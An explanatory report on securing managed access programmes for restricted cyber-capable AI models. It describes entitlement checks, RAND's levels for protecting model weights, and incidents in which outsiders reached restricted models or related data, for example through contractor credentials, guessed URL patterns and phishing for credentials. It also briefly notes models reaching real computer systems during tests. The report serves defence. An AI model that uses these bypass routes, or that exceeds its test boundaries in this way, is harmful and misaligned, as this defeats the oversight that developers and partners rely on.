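# Supply-chain security in managed access programmes for AI models

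## Managed access programmes and the organisations they rely on

In a managed access programme, the company that trains an AI model (the developer) lets only approved organisations or people use it. Developers run these programmes for models they consider too dangerous for general release. In 2026 these have mostly been models that are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An approved organisation, or partner, might be a bank that scans its own code with the model or a security firm that scans its clients' code.

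Managed access programmes also rely on other firms. Suppliers provide what the developer depends on, such as cloud computing, software or data. Deployment contractors have access to the developer's systems or models because they help to test, run or support them. Contractors and partners have their own suppliers and customers, known as fourth parties, with whom the developer has no direct agreement. In this context, supply-chain security means keeping the model restricted even though many of these organisations have some of what is needed to access it.

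### Why developers restrict models

A developer could release a dangerous model to everyone or keep it in-house, and both are simpler than managed access. Neither is attractive for a model with cyber capabilities, because the same skills serve attack and defence. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may be an engineer about to patch the code or an intruder who has obtained it, and the request alone does not show which. A filter strict enough to stop the intruder also stops the engineer. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. The main argument for managed access is that checking who is asking supplies some of the information missing from the request.

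In April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering. A general release would have given attackers this ability on the same day as the people who had to write the fixes.

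Keeping the model in-house would have left the flaws in place while competitors caught up. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, restricting access gives defenders limited time, and its value depends on how many flaws they fix in that time.

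Developers also mix the options. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its model Astra after safety tests showed that it had critical hacking abilities. Days later, Axios reported, OpenAI offered approved defenders a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI has since released Astra with standard safeguards, and reduces the model's refusals on cyber work only for organisations in the stricter tier of its access programme. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and restricts access to Claude Mythos 5.2, but the two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public version has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. A "restricted model" can therefore be a model that the public already uses, offered to approved users with fewer restrictions.

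There is disagreement about how many organisations should get access. OpenAI's April action plan, according to TechInformed, rejected both unrestricted release and access limited to a few selected organisations. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Selective access also has commercial effects. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that it lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A small group is easier to guard, but it leaves out most of the people with systems to protect. Anthropic, which started with a smaller group, conceded in its June announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

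The second case is biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. A model that predicts how readily a new virus spreads could guide vaccine development or help someone design a more dangerous variant. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes rules for developers and hosting platforms to adopt. It was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, but NTI does not run it as a programme. The framework sorts tools into four risk levels and requires more of users as the risk rises. It also distinguishes users who receive the full model from those who reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model on somebody else's machines.

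| Risk level of the tool | Who may receive the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

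From level 2 upwards, API access has the same requirements as the level below. The host keeps the model, can monitor its use, and can keep the guardrails in place. Carter and Butchello's interviewees raised two difficulties that are less acute for cyber programmes. Many journals and funders require scientists to publish their data and tools, which creates strong pressure to hand over the full model. The usual evidence of legitimacy also favours researchers at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

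### The main programmes

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare. That brought the total to roughly 200, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access. Anthropic chose partners based on the likely effects of an attack on them, and estimated that for most, a major attack could affect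 more than 100 million people.

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes. Until then the scheme had given vetted security workers fewer refusals on the company's Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos:

- Defense Access covers defensive work such as incident response. Individuals as well as organisations may apply, and there is no default limit on users.
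- Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with the owner's permission in order to test them. Each may have up to 75 approved users.
- Specialized Access is for authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews every application in collaboration with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

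Anthropic's security requirements for applicants get stricter from the first tier to the last. Even so, the programme is much more open than in April, when it included about fifty organisations. Individuals are now eligible, and the target for a decision on Defense Access is two days. Biologists apply for Mythos through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

OpenAI started earlier and aimed to reach a wider group of users. On 5 February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that relied on identity checks and offered more permissive models by invitation only. By 14 April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The most trusted of them could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of a general model trained to refuse fewer security requests. In May OpenAI introduced Daybreak, a broader cyber-defence programme. It added two tiers to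 Daybreak on 10 August, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

Trusted Access for Cyber is now also called Daybreak Access. OpenAI accepts individuals and organisations into Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on several general models. Daybreak Red adds models specialised for cyber work, and only organisations may apply. Organisations in Red need further approval to use the newest of those models, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI was at first limiting it to a small number of customers for fear of misuse.

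Both developers also let security firms use restricted models to serve the firms' customers, who receive outputs such as a suggested patch but cannot prompt the model themselves.

### The path of a request

Suppose an analyst at a partner bank wants to use a restricted model to check the bank's payment code. The developer must first approve the bank and attach a grant to its account. An administrator at the bank then assigns the grant to a workspace, a separate area within the account, and adds the analyst to it. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* sets out this procedure. OpenAI's is similar. After approval, Daybreak stays off until someone at the customer switches it on for particular users or projects. In both cases, the developer approves the organisation, which then chooses the individual users. Anthropic advises partners to reserve each tier for the staff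 whose work needs it and to give everyone else no grant. This follows the security principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its task requires.

The analyst typically logs in through the bank's single sign-on, a system in which one login opens many services. The bank and the firm that supplies its login software control this step. If the analyst changes jobs and nobody closes the account, the login may still work after the reason for granting access has ended, a problem known as access persistence.

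A successful login produces a credential, which is anything that proves a right of access. A person usually gets a token that lasts for the session. A program may use an API key, a secret string that usually works for whoever holds it. The developer issues API keys and sets the rules for them, but the bank has to store them safely. Someone who copies a key needs no password, which is presumably why Anthropic is phasing long-lived keys out of its programme.

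The request then goes to an endpoint, the network address at which the model receives requests, which either the developer or a cloud host may run. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through its own API and through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. OpenAI warned in April that it may have less information about the user, the environment and the purpose when requests come through third-party platforms. Bedrock does not yet support the human review of safety flags that Anthropic requires by default, so only organisations with an exemption from Anthropic's data-retention rules can use the verification programme there.

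The server then runs the entitlement check, which tests whether this user may use this particular model. It applies the developer's rule to the credential, the workspace or project the credential belongs to, and the model name in the request. On Anthropic's system, a 401 error indicates an expired session or token, or a credential for the wrong workspace, while a 404 indicates a wrong model name or a request from outside the workspace. An outsider who knows the name of a restricted model should still be unable to use it. OpenAI notes that some Daybreak models do not appear in the list its API returns, though approved customers can request them directly, and that selecting a model does not grant access to it. An impostor with an approved analyst's credential would pass the check, because the server identifies users by their credentials.

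The request now reaches the model server, which holds the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The developer controls the model and its safeguards, but a cloud host often owns the machines. Some safeguards still apply to approved customers, and OpenAI's systems may block, slow or reroute their requests.

The developer normally logs the exchange. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default to watch for misuse. It plans to let eligible customers hold the data in infrastructure they control, and some already have exemptions. Investigators need these logs to work out what an intruder did, but the logs may also contain the bank's code and the flaws in it, so attackers have a reason to target whoever stores them. The answer goes back to the bank, which decides who sees it next.

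A deployment contractor may skip the first half of this path, because someone who tests the model on the developer's own systems can reach it without going through any partner's login or administrator.

### Four kinds of loss

Outsiders can gain use of the model, a copy of its weights, information about the programme, or the results that partners produce. These losses differ mainly in what anyone can do about them afterwards.

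When an outsider gains use of the model, the model itself stays on the server, so the developer or the partner can revoke access by making existing credentials and sessions stop working. According to TechInformed, OpenAI insisted in its April plan on being able to cut quotas, require a fresh login, downgrade a user's tier or remove access. A developer can also switch off a whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 after a US government export control directive. Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organisations.

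Access can be revoked only after somebody notices the intruder. The exposure window runs from the start of unauthorised access until the cut-off, and changes to a project's access at OpenAI can take up to 15 minutes to take effect. The intruder keeps anything produced in the meantime, such as a working attack. The reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a loss of use.

A developer cannot revoke access to stolen weights, because whoever copies them can run the model on other machines, with no login, entitlement check or log. Carter and Butchello explain that people with a full model can remove its guardrails, train it further and pass it on, and that once all its components are public, some version will probably always be available. They were writing about deliberate release, but a stolen copy that spreads has the same effect. The thief does need enough computing power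 to run a very large model, and the theft matters less once other developers' models catch up, but the developer still cannot recover the weights. Where the public and restricted versions are one underlying model, as with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the weights behind the public product presumably need the same protection, because the entitlement check that separates the two groups of users does not stop someone from copying the file.

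Information about a programme includes who takes part, what the model can do, its internal name and how requests reach it. Platformer reported in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that a draft Anthropic post about Mythos leaked before the launch through human error and a misconfigured content management system. A leak of this sort does not let anyone use the model, but an attacker can learn from it what to look for and whom to target. The developer can make some of the leaked information useless by changing an address or a name, but it cannot make the rest secret again.

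Partners' findings may be the most immediate danger in the supply chain. By June 2026 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck. An attacker can exploit an unpatched flaw without ever having had access to the model. ERP Today warned in *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* that the accumulated findings could become a target. For many flaws that still lacked a fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the details. If a list of flaws leaks, revoking access to the model does not help, and whoever maintains the software has to patch it. Partners also work with third parties to sort through the findings, so firms that the developer has never vetted may hold details of some flaws.

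## The developer's own systems and staff

A developer that runs a managed access programme keeps the model weights on one set of machines and runs much of the rest of its business on software bought from other firms. The best-documented failures of 2026 were on the business side. They exposed information rather than weights, although some of that information could help an attacker reach a partner.

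### Storing and serving the weights

The weights of a leading model fill a very large file, and the developer needs several copies of it. Engineers keep the finished version in storage, and each group of chips that answers requests has to load the whole model into memory. Encryption protects the stored copy. The chips ordinarily work on decrypted numbers, though, so someone who takes control of a serving machine may be able to read them. (Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory, narrows this gap.)

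An intruder who breaks into one of these machines, or an employee whose job includes reading the storage, can copy the weights. An intruder on a serving machine might also use the model without taking the weights, by sending it requests directly and skipping the entitlement check.

Model weights are large files, which makes them slower to steal. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than nine days, which gives the security team more time to notice. Anthropic described a limit of this kind in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), along with a rule that a second person must approve certain sensitive actions. A thief could cut the copying time to a quarter by first compressing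 the weights to a quarter of their size, and the cap doesn't protect copies left outside the protected network.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual yardstick for protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND. It lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights, including bribery, stolen passwords and tampering with hardware before delivery. It also defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer at each level could probably stop.

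| Security level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough scale of the attacker's operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies on routine operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
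| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND listed protective measures for each level. Its more urgent recommendations were to move all copies of the weights onto a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access to the weights, and set up an insider-threat programme. It judged that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

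The levels measure only protection against the theft of model weights, so a developer at level 4 could still expose its list of partners through a badly configured sales tool.

Among developers, Google DeepMind ties its promises most directly to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends level 2 for a model that would give attackers substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks, level 3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate it. Level 2 looks low for the kind of model that developers now restrict, because RAND places governments' hacking agencies at levels 4 and 5. *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it expects foreign governments, among others, to try harder to get at its newest models as their hacking abilities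 improve.

Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard aims to stop criminal groups and most other attackers outside government. It excludes the most sophisticated state attackers and, since a revision that same month, sophisticated insiders. This is roughly level 3 on RAND's scale without the part about insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it, and that the standard no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It cited RAND's view of level 5 as one reason a single company could not promise everything.

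OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists families of controls, such as vetting suppliers and commissioning independent audits, without committing to a RAND level.

These policies are targets, and developers publish few details of their defences, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a company has met its own. In the stock market filing that Johnson covered for the news site CyberScoop, Anthropic acknowledged going ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses" and said that it might do so again. It also gave no assurance that its "access regimes" would be adequate or that nobody would bypass them. Companies write such passages partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of any particular weakness, though they do show that Anthropic's lawyers were unwilling to promise that managed access will work. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told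 Johnson that the filing and Anthropic's record showed a company putting profit ahead of safety and moving about as fast as it could.

### Identity systems and cloud hosts

A developer's identity system controls who can log in and what they can access. It covers programs as well as people, because software needs permission to fetch weights from storage or write logs. The system can fail when an employee types a password into a fake login page, when an administrator grants an account more access than it needs, or when nobody closes an old account.

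The harm from a stolen login depends on what the account can do. A salesperson's login exposes information about customers. An account that can grant partners access to the model is much more useful to an attacker, who could approve an organisation of their own and then use the model like any other customer. An administrator of the serving machines may be able to reach the weights. The practical reason for least privilege inside the developer is that it limits what an attacker can reach with any one stolen login.

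An attacker who compromises the identity system does not need anyone's password. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China used a Microsoft signing key it had obtained to forge login tokens, and read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. The US State Department had discovered the intrusion from its own logs. No AI model was involved, but an entitlement check has the same weakness, because the server accepts a well-forged token as genuine.

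Microsoft is also one of the cloud hosts through which Anthropic offered Mythos Preview. A cloud host protects the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers' work separate, while the developer decides which accounts can reach its part of the cloud. A failure by either can expose the developer's systems, even if the other has done its job well. If the host runs the model on its own machines, the weights are at risk. If it only passes requests along, an intruder might still be able to use the model or read what partners send and receive, including details of flaws in their code.

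Offering a model through several clouds also conflicts with RAND's advice to keep copies in few places. Partners benefit because they can use the model where their data already is. But with each added cloud, the developer has to rely on another security team and may see less of what happens there, as OpenAI warned about third-party platforms in April.

### Software dependencies

Developers write only part of the code that runs on their systems. The rest comes from suppliers and from volunteers who maintain free software, and most of it arrives indirectly, because components depend on other components. A developer may not know that it uses a component until someone finds a flaw in it.

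An attacker can plant harmful code in a software component. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a library that many AI researchers use to train models. For five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux received the malicious package, which copied files and login keys from their machines. The PyTorch team then replaced the package and told users to remove it.

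In the other, the component contains an honest mistake. In September, Johnson (2026) reported in *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw* that researchers at the security firm Hacktron had used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to find a flaw in widely used software for decoding images. An attacker could use the flaw to run code on other companies' systems. It exposed parts of Meta's main products and a code repository at OpenAI. The suppliers have since patched it.

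A code repository is some distance from the weights. Reading it yields information about how a company's systems work, along with any passwords that programmers have carelessly left in the code. Changing it would be worse, because altered code could end up on the machines that serve the model. Revocation is of limited use here. A company can cancel a stolen login in one place, but it has to patch a faulty component everywhere it appears. (Test environments are a separate boundary with failures of its own, among them the three incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).)

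### Business software and the Cathedral intrusion

Business software holds a developer's contacts, contracts, personnel records and internal messages. Much of its value comes from connecting products, so that a sales tool can read the calendar and a meeting recorder can post its notes to a chat channel. Each connection needs a standing permission, and an attacker who compromises one product may be able to use its permissions in the others. In August 2025 attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to export records that its customers kept in Salesforce, a separate product for managing customer relations. Google's threat intelligence staff estimated that more than 700 companies may have been affected.

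Anthropic had a similar experience in October 2026, when Cathedral, a security startup then a few months old, tested its systems under a programme that invites outsiders to find and report flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how Cathedral's AI agents got in through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. Nobody has publicly named the vendors or the flaws.

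The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays the Post's account in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). According to Cathedral, its agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said those parts held business contacts for some customers and partners, as well as basic records of user accounts. It also said Cathedral had not reached customers' messages to the models, the models' replies, source code or weights.

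The two companies largely agree about the entry but disagree about its significance. Cathedral wrote that ordinary weaknesses in business software are enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations, and called its findings a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, and had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to other firms' products. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules and of not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the minimum, in line with good research practice.

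Cathedral and Anthropic both have an interest in how the story is received. Cathedral sells security tools to companies and the government, and an unnamed official told the Post that three federal agencies had recently hired it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The most useful outside judgement comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, who read the draft at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. Stamos said that connecting outside applications to internal systems is hard for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed its software vendors better. A month earlier, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had also criticised its reliance on conventional commercial software and objected to a private company building this kind of technology over Slack.

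The 12 hours is the time the agents took to find a way in, not the length of the exposure. Anthropic's monitoring flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before the startup reported it, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), and Anthropic cut off access the same day. The statement leaves open how much the monitoring missed. Anthropic then disabled the affected products until their vendors confirmed a fix, and said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. The response was quick, but the agents had already read the records by then, and a spy would not have reported the intrusion.

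### Publishing and code-release systems

A publishing system is designed to make things public, and it protects a secret only until the planned release date. It can therefore fail without an attacker. If someone puts a file in the wrong place or overlooks a setting, the system can publish the secret early.

Anthropic's plans for Mythos became known on 26 March 2026, twelve days before the launch, when Fortune reported that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. The files included a draft blog post about the model. The content management system behind Anthropic's website made uploaded files public unless someone changed the setting. Anthropic closed the store after Fortune contacted it, and blamed human error in how staff had configured the system. Platformer's account gives the same cause. Since the company and both news organisations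 agree, it is fairly certain that the draft was exposed by a mistaken setting rather than stolen.

The draft named the model and described it as far ahead of other models in hacking ability, which gave outsiders a reason to look for it nearly two weeks before Anthropic had planned to reveal it. Knowing a model's name can help someone guess its URL. One commentator told SiliconANGLE that the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April took only a contractor, "a URL pattern" and a guess. Nobody has shown that the people involved used the leaked draft.

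Within days Anthropic made a second mistake of this type. It published an update to its coding tool, Claude Code, that included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the tool's source code. Within hours people had copied the code across the hosting site GitHub, according to Digital Applied, a company blog. The blog also warned that attackers could study the code to design traps for AI coding agents. The risk is plausible, but the blog cites no attack that used the code. Anthropic attributed the release to human error in packaging and said it exposed no customer data or credentials.

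Both incidents exposed information. After the second, Anthropic could replace its own file and ask GitHub to remove copies, but it could not delete the copies on other people's computers. The useful controls act before publication. A content system can keep files private until somebody deliberately publishes them, and a release system can refuse any package that contains a file not on an approved list.

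### Staff

Every system above depends on employees with legitimate access to it. They may make mistakes, as the people who configured Anthropic's website did, or abuse their access on purpose. Deliberate abuse is harder to spot because the login is genuine and much of the activity looks like normal work. An employee with the right access could cause any of the four losses, and one without it can still learn a good deal by being in the building.

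In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI had found the device behind a television on 30 September. The room had no camera at the time, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed the engineer near the room about half a dozen times that month, without permission to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed the engineer coming in and checking behind the television. US prosecutors also say the engineer had used a workplace productivity tool to ask about buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI reported the matter to the FBI and fired the engineer.

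The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), reported that the engineer had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025 and allegedly planted the device around 28 September. If that is right, OpenAI found it within about two days. ABC News noted that the complaint does not explain what the engineer, a Saudi citizen, might have wanted with any recordings.

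There is little evidence of espionage so far. On 24 November a judge allowed the engineer's release on a $1 million bond (Compton, 2026, *Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI executive conference room to be freed*). The defence said prosecutors had conceded that they had found no new evidence of trade secret theft and none that the engineer was an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors opposed the release and replied that their investigation was not over, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), which relays CNBC's report. The article also says that the judge saw no imminent risk of flight and that the trial will start in January. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* adds that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government.

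In March 2024 the Justice Department announced the indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, for copying confidential files about AI technology from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The files concerned the chips and software of Google's AI data centres rather than model weights, and Ding already had access to them through his job.

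The two cases call for different defences. Limits on what each employee can open and alarms on large transfers help protect against copying. Neither would detect a microphone, which picks up conversations that never pass through a computer. In a managed access programme, those conversations might cover which applicants to approve or which safeguards are not working. OpenAI found the device, but until then the company had left an executive meeting room without a camera.

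### Assurances about "core systems"

After an incident, companies commonly say that their core systems were unaffected. For an AI developer, "core systems" usually means the weights, the source code and customers' conversations with the model. Anthropic said roughly this about Cathedral. In the case of its former engineer, OpenAI said it had "no indications" of improper access to weights, source code or customer data.

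Such a statement is informative about the weights, because they sit on separate systems that a good security team watches closely. Anthropic's statement also has some support from the published accounts of Cathedral's draft, which don't mention its agents getting near the weights. Cathedral would have had every reason to include this if it had happened. OpenAI's wording is more cautious, as it should be early in an investigation. It covers only what the company had found by then, and its reliability depends on the company's logs.

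The assurance is much less informative about the other three losses. Cathedral's agents accessed contacts for some of Anthropic's customers and partners, so information did get out. Anthropic may have been using "partner" in the ordinary business sense, and public accounts don't specify whether these customers and partners included members of its managed access programmes. The phrase "customer data" can also mislead. According to Anthropic, customers' conversations were safe but basic records of their accounts were not, and a customer might reasonably consider both to be its data.

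An attacker could use such records to gain access to a restricted model. For example, a power company's contract in a sales system might show that the company has access to the model, how many of its staff may use it, and the name of the administrator who assigns them. Calendars and messages might add the name of the company's account manager at the developer. With these details, an attacker can send the administrator a convincing request to log in again on a fake page. If the administrator does so, the attacker gets a genuine credential that passes the entitlement check, without having to breach the developer's core systems. Nobody has reported that this happened after the Cathedral intrusion, but the risk is why partner lists deserve better protection than most sales records get.

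Internal messages can be a shorter route, because employees sometimes paste passwords or API keys into them. The messages may also contain partners' findings, because Anthropic's staff help verify and disclose the flaws that partners find. Nothing published about Cathedral suggests that its agents saw any of these findings, but Anthropic's list of what the agents did not reach does not mention the findings either.

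A partner would want to know whether its own records were exposed, whether any credentials were stored with them and have since been replaced, and whether its findings were kept in the same systems. Anthropic said it had informed federal officials about the intrusion. The accounts by Chowdhary and 凤凰网 do not mention any notice to the customers and partners whose contacts Cathedral could see, and these are the people a fake login page would target.

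## Deployment contractors and the Claude Mythos Preview case

Anthropic published the names of its main partners in Project Glasswing, but the first outsiders known to have used Claude Mythos Preview reportedly gained access through a deployment contractor that helps the company evaluate its models. Contractors attract less attention than partners, yet some can use a restricted model earlier and with fewer limits.

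### What contractors do and why they get wide access

Developers pay outside firms to test new models, score their answers, look for dangerous behaviour and help run the service. In *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, Jungco cites a Financial Review report that AI labs commonly use contractors to test models.

A partner usually wants a model for a purpose it can describe in advance, so the developer can limit access to that purpose. A tester's needs are harder to predict. To judge whether a new model has improved, a tester needs older versions for comparison, and needs the new one before the developer has approved any partner. A standing right to use whatever model is under evaluation takes the least administration, but it automatically covers models that did not exist when the developer granted it, including any that later prove too dangerous to release.

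Testers may also use a model with weaker safeguards than the one partners use, because safeguards interfere with measuring what a model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company deliberately ran its models without cyber safeguards in several cybersecurity evaluations that went wrong in 2026.

Staff turnover can leave contract workers with access they should no longer have. They move between projects, and when one leaves, the contractor must notice and tell the developer, who must then cancel the login. If either company fails to do its part, the worker can still log in. A partner can have the same problem with its own staff, but a single administrator can usually fix it.

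Some firms also let a whole team share one account. This saves time when people join, but the developer's logs then show only which firm used the model, and nobody can cut off one person without changing the login for everyone.

The problem is worse when the work happens in a vendor environment, meaning machines and software that the contractor runs. Suppose 30 evaluators log in to such an environment, which forwards all their requests to the developer under a single API key. Only the contractor can tell the 30 people apart, so the developer depends on the contractor to enforce any rule about who may use which model. Developers publish little about these arrangements, and it is unclear how common each one is.

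### What happened in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since (*Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, 2026). Its reporters saw documents and spoke to an anonymous source, who supplied screenshots and demonstrated the model live.

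The long extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* outline the group's method. One person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use models and software for that work. The group then made "an educated guess" about where to find Mythos, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. Details of the format had come out in an earlier breach at Mercor, a startup that works with AI developers on training. The users belonged to a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search sites such as GitHub for details developers have left exposed.

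The source told Bloomberg that the group had asked Mythos for things like simple websites, partly to avoid Anthropic's notice, and had not given it any cybersecurity tasks. The source also said the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

Bloomberg's anonymous source appears to be the contract worker, since Bloomberg says the source had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models. Someone in that position would know how the group got in, but would also have good reason to make it sound harmless. The live demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access, but much weaker evidence of how the group got it or what it had done with it over the previous two weeks.

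Anthropic said that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a third-party vendor environment. It added that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond that environment. Many outlets treated this statement as confirmation of the whole story. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* more carefully stated that Anthropic had confirmed receiving a report. By the next day, according to *Unauthorized Users Accessed Claude Mythos, New Reports Suggest* (Alger, 2026), the company had confirmed to CBS News that it was investigating.

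Anthropic does not appear to have published the results. It has not publicly named the vendor, explained the cause or said when it revoked the group's access. Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name, citing security. Anthropic's August statement about a "failure of operational security" concerned other incidents, in which its models had reached real computer systems during tests. Anthropic expanded the programme in June, six weeks after Bloomberg's report on the April case.

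### Where the accounts conflict

Most of the coverage draws on one Bloomberg article, so a detail repeated in many reports may still have a single source. Later writers also changed some details, and some of those changes affect which safeguard appears to have failed.

The reports disagree mainly about credentials. In the extracts on Slashdot, Bloomberg says only that the group used access the person had as a contract worker. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used that person's access credentials. PitchBook's *神话* ("Mythos") refers to "shared contractor credentials", which could mean either a team account at the contractor or a personal login that the worker lent to friends. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the worker opened the model to "colleagues", which suggests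 other employees rather than friends on Discord. Bloomberg's wording is compatible with most of these versions but doesn't establish any of them, and nobody has shown that the group passed around an API key.

It is also unclear whether the worker was still employed by the contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes someone "currently employed" there. Bloomberg wrote that the person had "performed contract work" for the company, which could describe a current or former worker. This was a case of access persistence if the job had ended, or misuse of a valid access right if it had not.

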